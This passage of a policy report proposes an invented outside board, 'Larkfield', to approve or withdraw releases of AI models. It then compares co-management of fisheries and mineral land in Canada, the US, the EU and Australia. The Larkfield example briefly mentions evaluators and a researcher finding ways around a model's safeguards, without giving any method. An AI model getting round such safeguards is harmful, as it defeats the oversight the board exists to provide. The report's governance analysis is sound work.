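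Competition law is another obstacle to a shared limit. American law restricts agreements between competitors, and a promise by rival developers to hold back their best products could look like an agreement to limit supply. A safety motive may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Developers would be at less legal risk if each adopted a limit independently, but then any of them could drop it. Several developers could use the same board, though the board would have to keep their plans secret from one another and judge each model separately. The most secure solution is a law that sets the limits or expressly permits the agreement.

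### One release, from submission to withdrawal

Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield, has a board of seven outsiders. Each serves a single six-year term, is paid from an endowment and may not work for Larkfield for three years after leaving. Like Anthropic's Trust, the board holds a special share, but this share bars Larkfield from releasing a more capable model without the board's consent. Larkfield must also give five working days' notice of every launch, so the board has time to ask a court to stop one it has not approved.

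On day 1, Larkfield submits its risk report, raw test results, a description of its safeguards, a list of incidents and any written objections from staff. The embedded evaluators notice that the results of some failed tests are missing. The board's time limit doesn't start until Larkfield supplies them on day 5, so late or incomplete evidence delays Larkfield without reducing the board's time for review.

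**Deadline.** The board has 28 days to decide, which should be enough because the evaluators have known the model since training. If the board gives no answer, the model stays unreleased, but a standby panel takes over the case and must decide within a week. This avoids both an automatic release and an indefinite wait.

**Vote.** The figures come from the earlier worked example. Releasing now earns $100 million, and repairing the model first earns $80 million. Larkfield estimates a 0.4% chance of a $5 billion accident, while the evaluators, who have found a way around a safeguard, estimate 1%. Waiting is better if the chance is above 0.5%, so the decision depends on whose estimate the board believes. The evaluators show that their method of getting around the safeguard works in 30 of 200 attempts. A motion to approve the release unconditionally fails 4 to 3.

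**Conditions.** The board then votes 6 to 1 to let 50 vetted customers use the model immediately. Everyone else must wait until the method works no more than once in 1,000 attempts. Larkfield earns some money in the meantime, and the evaluators learn how the model behaves in practice.

**Appeal.** Larkfield appeals the second condition to a panel of a retired judge and two engineers. The panel can send a decision back to the board if the board ignored evidence, gave no reasons or had a conflict of interest, but it cannot approve a release itself. It finds that the board never explained why it chose one in 1,000. The board reconsiders, settles on one in 200 and gives its reasons. Larkfield passes the test and releases the model generally, about a month later than planned.

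**Emergency withdrawal.** Two months later, a researcher reports a new way around the safeguards. Any three board members can suspend the model immediately, but they must give Larkfield their evidence in writing. The suspension ends after five days unless a majority of the board confirms it. Larkfield shows that weaker models already on the market can do the same thing, and the board lets the suspension lapse. Anthropic made a similar argument about Fable 5 in June, but its models were offline for more than two weeks.

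This procedure would cost Larkfield money, and a rival might use the month to win Larkfield's customers. The board could shorten the delay, but not eliminate it, by approving minor updates automatically and starting its review before training ended. It might also consider a rival's likely release, as in the earlier example, provided the board's own evaluators made the forecast.

Larkfield's stockholders might try to remove the board's power by changing the charter. Delaware law gives the holders of a class of shares a separate vote on amendments that would weaken that class, so the board could block the change. A merger can sometimes get around this protection, so the charter would have to cover mergers expressly.

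The board may still have been wrong. If the true chance of an accident was only 0.2%, an immediate release would have been worth $90 million after subtracting the expected harm, compared with $75 million for waiting. Larkfield would have lost up to $20 million in earnings. If it could sue the members for that sum, few people would agree to serve, and those who did would have a strong reason to approve everything. Victims of a wrongly approved model would find it much harder to sue, because they would have to prove that the board's approval caused their injuries. The members would therefore need protection from lawsuits over any decision they made honestly, with insurance paid for by the endowment. Larkfield could still appeal a careless refusal, but it could not recover its losses from the members.

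## How do co-management boards share authority over a natural resource?

No AI company has a board like Larkfield's, but governments have for decades shared decisions about fish, wildlife and land with people outside government. A co-management board typically decides how much people may catch or hunt, and sometimes when and with what equipment. Some members represent the government, and others represent people who use the resource or hold rights in it. A stricter limit costs somebody money every season, so the members regularly have to refuse what people want.

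### From consultation to joint decision

Fikret Berkes, Peter George and Richard Preston defined co-management in 1991 as "the sharing of power and responsibility between the government and local resource users". This definition does not specify how much power the users need. In 2003, Evelyn Pinkerton, who studies fisheries on Canada's Pacific coast, proposed that users must at least have a right to take part in the main decisions about how, when and where people fish, how much they catch and who may fish. By her test, a government that consults fishers but makes these decisions alone is not co-managing.

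Lars Carlsson and Fikret Berkes, in *Co-management: Concepts and Methodological Implications* (2005), warned against treating co-management as a fixed division of legal powers. Officials and users usually solve one problem after another, and power-sharing often develops from that work rather than coming before it. They therefore advised researchers to study both the formal agreement and who actually does each task, such as counting fish. The advice is sound, but a government can withdraw power that grew out of habit more easily than power written into law.

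Sevaly Sen and Jesper Raakjær Nielsen described a range of arrangements in *Fisheries Co-management* (1996). The last column of the table adds what would normally happen in a disagreement.

| Who decides | What the users do | If the two sides disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The government, which informs users | Receive instructions | The government's decision stands |
| The government, after consulting users | Give their views | The government's decision stands |
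| Both, as equal partners | Share in the decision | Nothing changes until they agree |
| Users, with the government's endorsement | Propose a decision | It depends on how easily the government can refuse |
| Users, who inform the government | Decide | The users' decision stands |

Only equal partners have a full shared veto. Canada and the Haida Nation come close to this in Gwaii Haanas, a protected area they manage together.

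### Why the two sides agree to share

Governments often share authority because they cannot manage the resource alone. Officials may not know where the fish are or have enough boats to patrol a long coast, and fishers who think a rule is unfair will find ways around it. Norway faced this problem in the Lofoten cod fishery in the 1890s, where crews with different gear competed for the same crowded grounds. Under an 1897 law, the fishers began to make many of the rules themselves.

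Users accept limits on their own catch because they also want limits on everyone else's. Pinkerton argued in 1989 that co-management is most likely to begin when people believe a fish stock is collapsing, or face a crisis of similar size. Until then, most users prefer to fish as they please, and most officials don't want to give up authority.

Indigenous nations often have a legal claim to bargain with. Washington State began to share salmon management with treaty tribes after losing in court. In the Nunavut Agreement of 1993, Inuit in the Canadian Arctic gave up their claim to Aboriginal title over a vast area. In exchange, they received rights that include a role in managing wildlife, and Canada gained certainty about who owned the land. The agreement is a treaty with constitutional protection, so the federal government cannot simply repeal it if it dislikes a wildlife decision.

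### What keeps a shared arrangement working

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed pastures, forests and irrigation water for centuries, along with others that had failed. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she identified eight design principles common to the lasting arrangements. Several directly concern shared authority.

Boundaries come first in her list. People need to know who may use the resource and where it ends, because otherwise anyone who limits their own use may just be leaving more for outsiders.

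Somebody also has to check that users obey the rules, and these monitors should be users themselves or accountable to users. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 let families send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed over the winter. The official who enforced it kept half of every fine, which gave him a good reason to look for violations.

Ostrom found that penalties usually started small and grew with repeated or serious offences. An otherwise honest user learns from a small fine that others are watching, but a ruinous fine for a first mistake could drive that user out of the arrangement.

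Even users who accept the rules will have disputes, so they need a quick and cheap way to settle them. Farmers around Valencia in Spain take quarrels over irrigation water to a court of their own elected officials, which meets every Thursday outside the cathedral.

Finally, the state has to recognise the users' right to make rules. Ostrom's reasoning is especially relevant to a veto. If officials will overturn a local rule on request, anyone who dislikes the rule can lobby them instead of obeying it.

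Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found Ostrom's principles well supported. But she had drawn them mainly from small communities whose members knew one another and expected to stay. The principles are less certain to work where large companies compete for the resource and can appeal to a minister.

### How a Nunavut harvest decision becomes law

The Nunavut Wildlife Management Board is a good example of how a shared decision works, because its treaty, the Nunavut Agreement, prescribes nearly every step. The rules are in the treaty's wildlife chapter, *Article 5*, published by Nunavut Tunngavik, the organisation that represents Inuit under the treaty.

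The board has nine members. Inuit organisations appoint four, the federal cabinet appoints three, and the territorial cabinet appoints one. The federal cabinet also appoints a chair from the board's nominations. The chair votes only to break a tie, so neither side's appointees can outvote the other's. Members serve four-year terms, and only the body that appointed a member can remove them, and only for cause. The board hires its own staff, can hold public hearings and has most of the powers of a commission of inquiry. The government funds the board and must approve its annual budget.

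Within the Nunavut Settlement Area, the board has "sole authority" to decide how much of a species people may harvest. This authority is weaker than the phrase suggests, because it is subject to the rest of the chapter, under which the government keeps "ultimate responsibility" for wildlife. A federal minister handles some species, including fish, and a territorial minister handles others.

1. The board decides by majority vote and sends its decision to the minister. It may not make the decision public yet.
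2. The minister has 60 days to accept the decision or reject it with written reasons, unless the two agree on a longer period.
3. If the minister does not reject the decision in time, it counts as accepted, and the minister must carry it out.
4. If the minister rejects it, the board must reconsider in light of the reasons and make a final decision, which it may publish.
5. The minister can then accept, reject or vary the final decision.

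The territorial procedure is nearly the same, but the minister has only 30 days.

At the first stage, delay favours the board, because a minister who is too busy or undecided to respond in time loses the chance to object. A minister who does object must give written reasons, which the board can answer. The board's position is much weaker at the later stage. The chapter sets no deadline for the minister to respond to a final decision, and it does not expressly require written reasons again. The minister can also replace the board's number with a different one instead of just rejecting it. In a presentation on the board's process, Akearok (2021) says the relevant minister "has the final say".

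The minister's discretion has limits. The board and the minister may restrict Inuit harvesting only as far as necessary for conservation, the treaty's system of sharing the harvest, or public health or safety. The minister can reject a few of the board's decisions, including some about how much Inuit need, only after finding that the evidence does not support them. In urgent and unusual circumstances the minister can act alone, but the board must then review the matter as soon as practicable.

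The treaty also fixes much of how people share a limited harvest. Inuit have first claim, up to a "basic needs level". One way to calculate it uses a five-year study of past harvests:

basic needs level = (largest annual harvest + average annual harvest) ÷ 2

Suppose hunters in one community took 120 animals in their best year and 100 in an average year. Their basic needs level is 110. If the board sets a limit of 160, the surplus is 50, and other residents can receive up to 14% of it, or seven animals, for their own use. Existing commercial operations come next, followed by new ventures sponsored by Inuit hunters' organisations. If the limit is 110 or lower, Inuit can take the entire harvest. The negotiators settled these priorities in advance, so the board doesn't have to decide one of the most contentious questions every year.

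Ministers sometimes use their power to change a harvest limit. Inuit in Nunavik, in northern Quebec, have a separate treaty with a similar procedure. The federal environment minister there reduced the annual limit on southern Hudson Bay polar bears from 28 to 23 and added restrictions on how hunters could take them. An Inuit organisation challenged the decision as far as the Federal Court of Appeal, in *Makivik Corporation v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2021).

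### The turbot dispute

The Nunavut board's authority over fish ends 12 nautical miles from the coast. Turbot, also known as Greenland halibut, migrate beyond that limit through the Davis Strait, between Baffin Island and Greenland, where large commercial boats catch them. Under Nunavut Tunngavik's *Article 15*, the chapter on marine areas, the government must seek the board's advice on any decision about these waters that would affect Inuit harvesting closer to shore. When it allocates commercial licences, it must also give "special consideration" to how near Nunavut's communities are to the fishery and how much they depend on the sea.

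A dispute over the 1997 quotas, described in the Federal Court's *Nunavut Tunngavik Inc. v. Minister of Fisheries and Oceans*, tested these duties. In 1994, Canada and Greenland had cut the total catch from 25,000 tonnes to 11,000 for fear of overfishing, and split it equally. Many people in Newfoundland's fishing industry wanted Canada to claim 70%. The board advised the minister not to take more than half unless Greenland agreed to take less, and it called Nunavut's existing 27% of the Canadian quota an absolute minimum. The department's head of fisheries management also recommended leaving the quotas roughly as they were, and warned that claiming 70% would lead to overfishing.

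On April 7, 1997, the minister, Fred Mifflin, announced that Canada would claim 60%. Greenland had not agreed to reduce its share. If it caught its usual 5,500 tonnes, the combined catch would be 12,100 tonnes, 10% above the limit scientists had recommended.

| Canadian quota, in tonnes | 1996 | 1997 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nunavut | 1,500 (27%) | 1,600 (24%) |
| Open competition among licensed Atlantic boats | 1,500 (27%) | 2,100 (32%) |
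| Canadian companies chartering foreign boats | 2,500 (45%) | 2,500 (38%) |
| Four companies from Labrador and northern Quebec | None | 400 (6%) |
| Total | 5,500 | 6,600 |

Nunavut received only 100 of the extra 1,100 tonnes. Most of the boats in the open competition came from Newfoundland, which is much farther from the fishery than Baffin Island is.

Nunavut Tunngavik sued, and the trial judge set the quotas aside. He held that the treaty required the government to share decision-making with the board, and he thought officials had been reluctant to do so. One official had written in an internal note that the department did not want a precedent obliging the minister to meet the board "to share decision making".

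The Federal Court of Appeal took a much narrower view of the board's role. In *Nunavut Tunngavik Inc. v. Canada (Minister of Fisheries and Oceans)* (1998), it held that the board's offshore function was "merely advisory". The minister had to seek the board's views and consider them in good faith, which he had done, but he did not have to follow them or explain to the board why he had not.

Even so, Mifflin's successor lost the appeal. The court found that the minister had either ignored or misunderstood the duty of special consideration, because he had cut the nearest communities' share while increasing that of distant competitors. A separate legal duty could therefore stop a decision that the board's advice could not. The victory was limited because the judgment came 15 months after the announcement, when the 1997 quotas no longer mattered much in practice.

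The legal duty proved weak in the following years. In September 1999 a court upheld a 27% share for Nunavut for 1998 to 2002, according to Rodrigue, in *NTI will fight federal court turbot ruling*. Inuit had asked for 80% to 95%. The Federal Court of Appeal (2000) dismissed their challenge, reasoning that judges should defer heavily to the minister on how to divide a fixed quota among competing groups.

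In the Federal Court case *Nunavut Wildlife Management Board v. Minister of Fisheries and Oceans* (2009), the board itself challenged the minister's approval of a permanent transfer of 1,900 tonnes of turbot quota between southern companies. The judge found that the minister had "blatantly disregarded" the board's submissions and his own deputy's advice, but let the transfer stand because it followed existing government policy. The legal scholar Nigel Bankes calls this result strange in *Two Decades of Nunavut Fisheries Litigation and the Meaning of “Special Consideration”*.

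Inuit gained more from a political decision to give Nunavut all of Canada's new quota in the northern part of the strait, announced in Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Dhaliwal Announces Increased Turbot Allocation and Staff for Nunavut in 2001* (2000). The northern area now accounts for more than half of the Canadian catch limit. Nunavut's reserved quotas for 2026 total about 13,460 of 17,664 tonnes, or 76%, based on figures in Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2026 and 2027 Canadian Total Allowable Catch (TAC) and Allocations* (2025).

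This is a large increase from 24%, and the board achieved it without a veto offshore. But much of it came from opening new grounds, which took no fish from existing licence holders and so can be much easier for a minister to give to a community. In the southern part of the strait, where companies were already fishing, Nunavut has about half of the quota.

The dispute over existing licences continues. In May 2024 a court overturned the minister's approval of the transfer of one turbot and two shrimp licences from the seafood company Clearwater to a partnership owned by Mi'kmaq communities in Nova Scotia. Bankes explains that the minister had mentioned the duty of special consideration without showing how it affected the decision. More than 18 months later, Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2025) proposed reissuing the licences to the same partnership, which could keep fishing in the meantime. In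 its *QIA Response to Fisheries and Oceans Canada preliminary analysis* (2025), the Qikiqtani Inuit Association called the proposal extremely disappointing. The partnership's owners are also Indigenous communities, so satisfying one group's claim meant disappointing another.

In May 2026 a Nunavut minister was still asking Ottawa for "a better, fairer share" (Koblensky Varela, 2026, *Nunavut asks Ottawa for higher fishing quotas and commercial access to waters*). The court can require the federal minister to reconsider and give better reasons, but an advisory board cannot make a lasting change in who gets the fish.

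The board doesn't always ask for restraint either. The Nunavut Wildlife Management Board's *NWMB Decision on Total Allowable Catch and 100-tonne Inshore Quota* (2025) recommended the highest of three catch limits for 2026 and 2027. The scientific model gave a 67% chance that the stock would shrink by 2027, but less than a 1% chance that it would reach the critical zone. The board saw no conservation reason to limit access further, and the minister agreed. When the board opposed a higher catch in 1997, most of the extra fish would have gone to outsiders, whereas Nunavut now benefits most from a higher limit. The scientific evidence supported the board both times, but its members have an interest in the harvest as well as in the health of the stock.

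### What the large studies found

The best-known attempt to find out whether co-management generally works is *Leadership, Social Capital and Incentives Promote Successful Fisheries* (2011), by Nicolás Gutiérrez, Ray Hilborn and Omar Defeo. They gathered data on 130 co-managed fisheries in 44 countries from published studies, reports and interviews with experts. They recorded 19 features of each fishery and its management, then looked for those that best predicted a score combining ecological, social and economic success. Strong local leadership was the strongest predictor, followed by quotas for individuals or communities, social cohesion and protected areas. Enforcement and long-term management policy were weaker predictors.

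The result is useful to someone designing a co-managed fishery, but it does not show that sharing authority improves fisheries, because all 130 cases were co-managed. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A good leader may rescue a fishery, but a thriving fishery may also improve its leader's reputation, and knowing the outcome may influence how experts remember the leadership.

In *Comanagement of Coral Reef Social-Ecological Systems* (2012), Joshua Cinner and colleagues examined 42 co-management arrangements in Kenya, Tanzania, Madagascar, Indonesia and Papua New Guinea, using interviews with resource users and surveys of reef fish. Co-management largely met its social and ecological goals, though wealthier users tended to benefit more. An arrangement's rules and organisation strongly affected people's livelihoods and whether they complied, but had little effect on the condition of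 the reef. Overfishing depended most on access to markets and on how much people relied on the resource.

That last finding matters most for a veto under commercial pressure. A well-designed institution can persuade people to follow its rules, but those rules may allow too much fishing if a nearby market makes each extra fish valuable. High compliance would then be weak evidence that the institution was protecting the reef.

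In a 2011 meta-analysis, Louisa Evans, Nia Cherrett and Diemuth Pemsl looked for evidence of co-management's impact in developing countries. They started with 204 potential cases but found usable assessments for only 90 sites, in 29 case studies. Co-management generally seemed to benefit users, but most of the data came from the Philippines, and without those cases the researchers could draw few general conclusions. Laia d'Armengol and colleagues reached a more favourable view in a 2018 systematic review of small-scale fisheries. They found benefits for fish stocks, catches and participation, particularly where several kinds of users and organisations took part.

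A systematic review cannot include failures that nobody studied, however many studies it combines. Suppose half of 100 arrangements succeed, and researchers write about 80% of the successes but only 20% of the failures. The published record then contains 40 successes and 10 failures, an apparent success rate of 80%. Adding more studies chosen in the same way will make this estimate look more precise but no more accurate.

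Governments and charities may also start co-management where people already cooperate and the stock can recover, and those places might have improved anyway. To estimate the effect of sharing authority, researchers need similar places without it and measurements from before it began. Evans and colleagues found few studies with either.

Relying on fishers' own reports of success adds another bias. They may tell an interviewer that a project has helped because they like the people running it or hope the funding will continue. They may also be reluctant to admit breaking the rules. Their answers are still the best evidence on some questions, such as whether they consider a rule fair, but fish counts are a better measure of fish populations. Cinner and colleagues had both kinds of evidence, which makes the gap they found between compliance and reef condition more convincing.

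A 2021 study by Tara Slough and colleagues avoided much of the selection problem by using randomised trials in six countries. They introduced community monitoring of a shared resource, such as a forest or water supply, in 400 randomly chosen communities and compared them with 347 others. Monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource and increased people's satisfaction with its management. This is stronger evidence for one of Ostrom's principles than case studies can provide. But the trials lasted about a year and tested monitoring alone, so they don't show whether a joint board would have resisted pressure from a company or a minister.

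### Does a seat on the board bring power?

The anthropologist Paul Nadasdy argues that co-management can extend the state's control while appearing to share it. In the 1990s he lived with the Kluane First Nation in Canada's Yukon and followed a committee set up to deal with a decline in wild sheep. Government biologists, hunting outfitters and Kluane people took part. In *Reevaluating the Co-Management Success Story* (2003), Nadasdy disputes the view of many observers that the committee was a success.

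For example, hunters were allowed to shoot older rams. Kluane elders said that younger sheep learned from these rams how to survive, so killing them harmed the herd beyond the drop in numbers. The biologists worked with population counts and had no obvious way to use this argument. They could accept the elders' knowledge of where and when people had seen sheep, because it fitted on a map or in a table, but much of the elders' other knowledge had no effect on policy.

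Nadasdy thinks co-management has a more basic problem than disrespect or bad faith. To be heard, a community has to talk about quotas and population estimates, hire staff who can read technical reports, and spend time in meetings that its members would otherwise spend on the land. It may gain some influence over how the state manages animals but lose the chance to ask whether people should manage animals that way at all. Its presence on the committee can also make the final decision look more legitimate than it is.

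The political scientist Graham White gives a more positive account in *Indigenous Empowerment through Co-management* (2020), a study of boards created by northern Canadian treaties. He accepts that the boards largely follow the state's procedures and fall short of self-government. But he finds that they have given Indigenous people substantial influence over decisions that governments used to make alone, and that governments usually accept what the boards decide or recommend.

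A high acceptance rate may mean that ministers respect the board, or that the board avoids decisions it expects them to reject. Routine decisions also raise the rate. For example, Adam Burns, a senior federal fisheries official, recently accepted the Nunavut board's decision to let turbot fishers carry up to 15% of their quota into a later year, and nobody seems to have had much reason to refuse it. The better test is a decision on which the two sides disagree and one of them stands to lose money.

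Some evidence from Nunavut counts against the charge of co-optation. The board works in Inuktitut as well as Canada's official languages, and in 2008 it took the minister to court, which a captured board would be unlikely to do. The treaty also required a $500,000 study of Inuit knowledge of bowhead whales, which Inuit believed had recovered from commercial whaling. Soon after the study began, the board had to set a harvest limit of at least one whale, subject to the usual review by the minister. Inuit thus obtained a change in who could hunt, based partly on their own knowledge.

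The change still took the form of a number in a government quota system, as Nadasdy could point out, but a community may reasonably prefer an imperfect share of the state's authority to none, especially when the state will regulate hunting anyway. His criticism is strongest where the board only advises. In the turbot dispute, the government could invite the board to meetings, consider its letters and then do nearly the opposite of what it recommended. The appeal court found this part of the process lawful.

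A Canadian law passed in November 2026 creates an independent watchdog to monitor how the federal government implements modern treaties, according to Nunatsiaq News' *Bill C-10 becomes law, creates modern treaty watchdog* (2026). The watchdog may expose a minister who neglects a duty such as special consideration. But the Nunavut Agreement itself gives the minister the final say over harvest limits, so better compliance with the treaty would not remove that power.

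## Did shared vetoes over fish and minerals hold when money was at stake?

Shared vetoes mostly held in four well-documented cases, although the powers differed greatly. American fishery councils are not allowed to set a catch limit above the one their scientists recommend. The Mirarr people of northern Australia have a contract with the company that holds the lease, which lets them refuse a uranium mine. In Gwaii Haanas, off Canada's Pacific coast, the Haida Nation and the federal government have equal representation on a management board, but the Haida needed a court order to keep a herring fishery closed. Washington State and its treaty tribes set salmon seasons together, and when they failed to agree in 2016, most people could not fish.

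### A ceiling that fishery councils may not exceed

Eight regional councils draw up the rules for fishing in US federal waters, which in most places begin three nautical miles from shore. The Secretary of Commerce approves their plans, and the Congressional Research Service (2023) describes the councils as co-managing these fisheries with NOAA, the federal agency for the oceans. American commercial fishermen land roughly $5 billion to $6 billion of fish and shellfish a year. Some of them sit on the councils, so members who vote for a strict limit can lose money as a result.

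The councils could once allow more fishing than their science committees advised. *Setting Annual Catch Limits* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2012) reports that overfishing continued to deplete many important stocks. In 2006 Congress amended the Magnuson-Stevens Act, the main federal fisheries law, to require every council to set annual catch limits no higher than its science committee recommends. The rule took effect in 2010 for stocks then subject to overfishing and in 2011 for most others.

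The steps in the table come from NOAA Fisheries' *Setting an Annual Catch Limit*, and the tonnages are for an invented fishery.

| Step | Who decides | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overfishing limit: a larger catch would probably be overfishing | The council, from scientific estimates | 10,000 tonnes |
| Ceiling, officially the "acceptable biological catch" | The science committee | 9,130 tonnes |
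| Annual catch limit | The council, at or below the ceiling | 9,130 tonnes |
| Annual catch target (optional) | The council | 8,800 tonnes |

The science committee sets its ceiling below the overfishing limit because nobody knows exactly how many fish there are. The optional target leaves a further margin for late or inaccurate catch reports. If the fish sell for $3,000 a tonne, the committee's reduction of 870 tonnes costs the fleet about $2.6 million a year.

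The council for the west coast calculates the reduction for many of its stocks with a formula:

ceiling = overfishing limit × e^(z × σ)

Here σ measures how uncertain the scientists are about the overfishing limit, and z depends on how large a chance of overfishing the council will accept. If the council accepts a 40% chance, z is about −0.25. With σ at 0.36, the ceiling is about 91.3% of the overfishing limit, or the 9,130 tonnes in the table. If the scientists were twice as uncertain, the ceiling would fall to about 8,330 tonnes.

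Under the formula, scientists estimate the uncertainty and the council chooses the acceptable risk of overfishing, which federal guidelines cap at 50%. By accepting a 45% risk instead of 40%, the council could raise the ceiling to about 9,560 tonnes. But once it has chosen a level of risk, it cannot reject the resulting ceiling because the fleet has had a bad year.

Each council also appoints its own science committee. Members must have strong scientific or technical credentials, which makes it harder to fill the committee with compliant people, but they are less independent of the council than the law's firm ceiling might suggest.

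### Did the ceiling reduce overfishing?

Overfishing has become much less common since the change. NOAA's annual *Status of Stocks* reports counted 41 stocks subject to overfishing in 2007, or 17% of stocks with a known status. At the end of 2023 there were 21, or about 6%. The share of stocks that were depleted fell less, from 24% to 18%. A stock can take many years to recover after overfishing ends, and warmer water or poor breeding can keep it small even if people fish lightly.

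The ceiling probably contributed to the improvement. NOAA Fisheries says that councils often set the catch limit equal to the ceiling, which suggests that some would have gone higher if the law had let them. But Congress had already ordered councils in 1996 to end overfishing and rebuild depleted stocks, and several fisheries introduced individual quotas around the same time as the ceiling. Scientists also assessed more stocks over the years, so the two percentages do not cover exactly the same stocks.

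The ceiling on catches held in New England's cod fishery, but its main weakness was that it depended on scientists' estimates. In 2011 scientists found that cod in the Gulf of Maine were in far worse condition than they had believed three years earlier. The catch limit for 2013 was 77% lower than the year before, a disaster for many small ports. Massachusetts sued the federal government over the new limits and lost in 2014. The cod still did not recover quickly. Fishermen had caught too many under earlier limits, partly because the estimates had been too optimistic.

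The industry has also tried to change the law. Strict catch limits can hurt fishing businesses and coastal communities in the short term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization Issues for the Magnuson Stevens Fishery Conservation and Management Act*. The report counts more than 30 bills to amend the Act over three Congresses, though they covered many subjects besides catch limits. In 2018 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have loosened the catch-limit rules, but the Senate did not take it up.

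In 2017 the federal government itself let anglers exceed the catch limit without asking the council to raise it. Private anglers in the Gulf of Mexico were due a three-day red snapper season in federal waters. After protests from anglers and politicians, the Commerce Department added 39 days. It admitted that anglers would substantially exceed their limit and that the extra fishing could delay the stock's recovery by several years. Two environmental groups sued, but the season ended before a court could rule.

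### When ministers can exceed the advice

Scientists in Europe also recommend catch limits, but the European Union's fisheries ministers can set higher ones. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, an intergovernmental body, provides most of the advice for Atlantic stocks. The European Commission then proposes limits, and the ministers decide, usually at a long meeting in December.

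In *Landing the Blame* (2016), Griffin Carpenter and colleagues compared the limits the ministers set from 2001 to 2015 with the scientists' advice. The ministers set about seven in ten limits above the advice, and the limits were on average 20% higher than the scientists had recommended. In the invented fishery, a limit 20% above the ceiling would be about 10,960 tonnes, which would use up the whole safety margin and exceed the overfishing limit.

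The way Europe divides its fish encourages this. Each country gets a fixed percentage of most quotas. A minister who wants more fish for the boats at home would struggle to take them from another country, but can get them by raising the total, which also gives every other country more. The harm comes later, when the stock is smaller and a different minister may be in office.

The two systems differ in other ways that could explain part of the gap. The United States controls most of its stocks alone, while the EU shares many with Norway and, since Brexit, with the United Kingdom. If those countries refuse to cut their catches, the EU's own cuts achieve less. European boats also often catch several species in one net. Scientists may recommend a catch of zero for a depleted species, but following that advice could force boats to stop fishing for healthy species too. Environmental groups and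 fishermen can more easily sue over catch limits in American courts than in the EU's.

European ministers also moved closer to the scientific advice over the 15 years, and in 2013 the EU adopted a legal target of fishing all stocks sustainably by 2020. It missed that target for many stocks, but fishing pressure in the north-east Atlantic fell substantially. Political pressure and better laws can therefore reduce overfishing even when scientists have no veto. The comparison gives some support to a firm ceiling, but we can't tell from it how much of the American improvement the ceiling caused.

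### The mine that the Mirarr refused

Jabiluka, one of the world's largest undeveloped uranium deposits, lies beside Kakadu National Park in Australia's Northern Territory. The Mirarr people are the traditional owners of the land, and much of the dispute over mining there has been about whether they ever agreed to it.

Australia's Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act 1976 gives traditional owners a veto over mineral exploration on Aboriginal land, a power few Indigenous peoples have. A company that wants to explore needs an agreement with the local land council, a public body that acts for the owners, and the council may agree only if it is satisfied that they consent. If the owners refuse, the company must normally wait five years before asking again. Since 1987 the owners have generally been unable to stop a mine once they have allowed exploration, though they can negotiate its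 terms. They therefore have to decide before exploration shows what is in the ground.

The federal government can override a refusal if the Governor-General, acting on ministers' advice, proclaims that the national interest requires the exploration licence. No government seems to have done this. Such a public override would hurt a government politically, though a government could accept that harm for a large enough deposit.

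At Jabiluka, the Northern Land Council gave the necessary consent in 1982, in return for payments and other conditions. The Northern Territory then granted a 42-year mining lease with an option to renew for ten more. The Mirarr have long disputed that their people freely agreed, and Green Career's *Jabiluka action launched* notes that they opposed the lease from the start. In 2024 Yvonne Margarula, the senior traditional owner, said, "My father said no, I've been saying no for over thirty years." But the Act gave the Mirarr no general right to withdraw consent once the council had given it.

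Energy Resources of Australia (ERA), which ran the neighbouring Ranger uranium mine, bought the lease in 1991 and began digging a tunnel to the ore in 1998. The project provoked some of Australia's biggest environmental protests. The mining company Rio Tinto gained control of ERA in 2000, and in 2005 ERA signed an agreement giving the Mirarr a new veto.

### What the 2005 agreement did

The agreement, set out in the Federal Court of Australia's *North Limited v Zentree Investments Limited* (2026), bars ERA from developing a mine, or even applying for permission to, without the traditional owners' approval. At least six senior members of the group must normally sign a written consent. An independent lawyer must confirm that the group received legal advice, and the land council must confirm that the group decided according to Aboriginal tradition. These conditions make it much harder for the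 company to rely on one disputed signature, as the Mirarr believe it once did.

If ERA breaks its promise, the agreement also allows a court to stop the work indefinitely, cancel any permit the company has obtained and order it to repair the damage. In exchange for the agreement, the Mirarr and the land council gave up some payments that ERA owed them. When they signed, Margarula said that "in future the decision is ours alone for the first time".

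ERA could keep asking the Mirarr to approve mining at Jabiluka. The parties have to meet at least once every four years to discuss approval in good faith, and ERA's internal plans still included developing Jabiluka in partnership with the Mirarr. But the Mirarr did not have to agree, and if they gave no answer, ERA could not mine the uranium.

SRK, a mining consultancy, valued ERA's mineral assets, almost entirely Jabiluka, at about A$333 million with the social, legal and political obstacles in place and A$928 million without them. The A$595 million difference reflects the expiring lease and the government's opposition as well as the veto. An economist who gave evidence for dissident shareholders put the value without obstacles at nearly A$3.7 billion, but the judge found that approach of little help.

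### The lease and the lawsuits

The contract's weakness was that it lasted only as long as the lease and the 1982 consent. When ERA applied in March 2024 to renew the lease for ten years, it said it had no plans to mine and argued that renewal was the best way to keep the Mirarr veto in place, according to World Nuclear News' *No extension to Jabiluka mineral lease*. The Mirarr opposed renewal and wanted the site to become part of Kakadu, where nobody could mine it.

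ERA's argument was partly sound. If the lease ended, a later government might try to open the land to another company that had never signed the 2005 agreement. The federal resources minister acknowledged this risk. But renewal would also have let ERA keep hoping to change the owners' minds. In July 2024 the federal minister advised against renewal, chiefly because the Mirarr objected so strongly, and the Northern Territory had to follow that advice because the mineral was uranium. The territory's mining minister called the wishes of the Mirarr "critical to this process and outcome", according to *Australia rejects Rio Tinto unit’s uranium mine lease renewal*. The territory also reserved the area so that no new mining lease could be granted once the old one expired.

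ERA sued within two weeks, arguing that the governments had treated it unfairly. Mining Weekly's *ERA sues Resources Minister after lease for Jabiluka uranium deposit not renewed* reports that another uranium company, Boss Energy, had just withdrawn an A$550 million offer for the site. The court kept the lease in force while it considered the case, so the veto contract stayed in force too.

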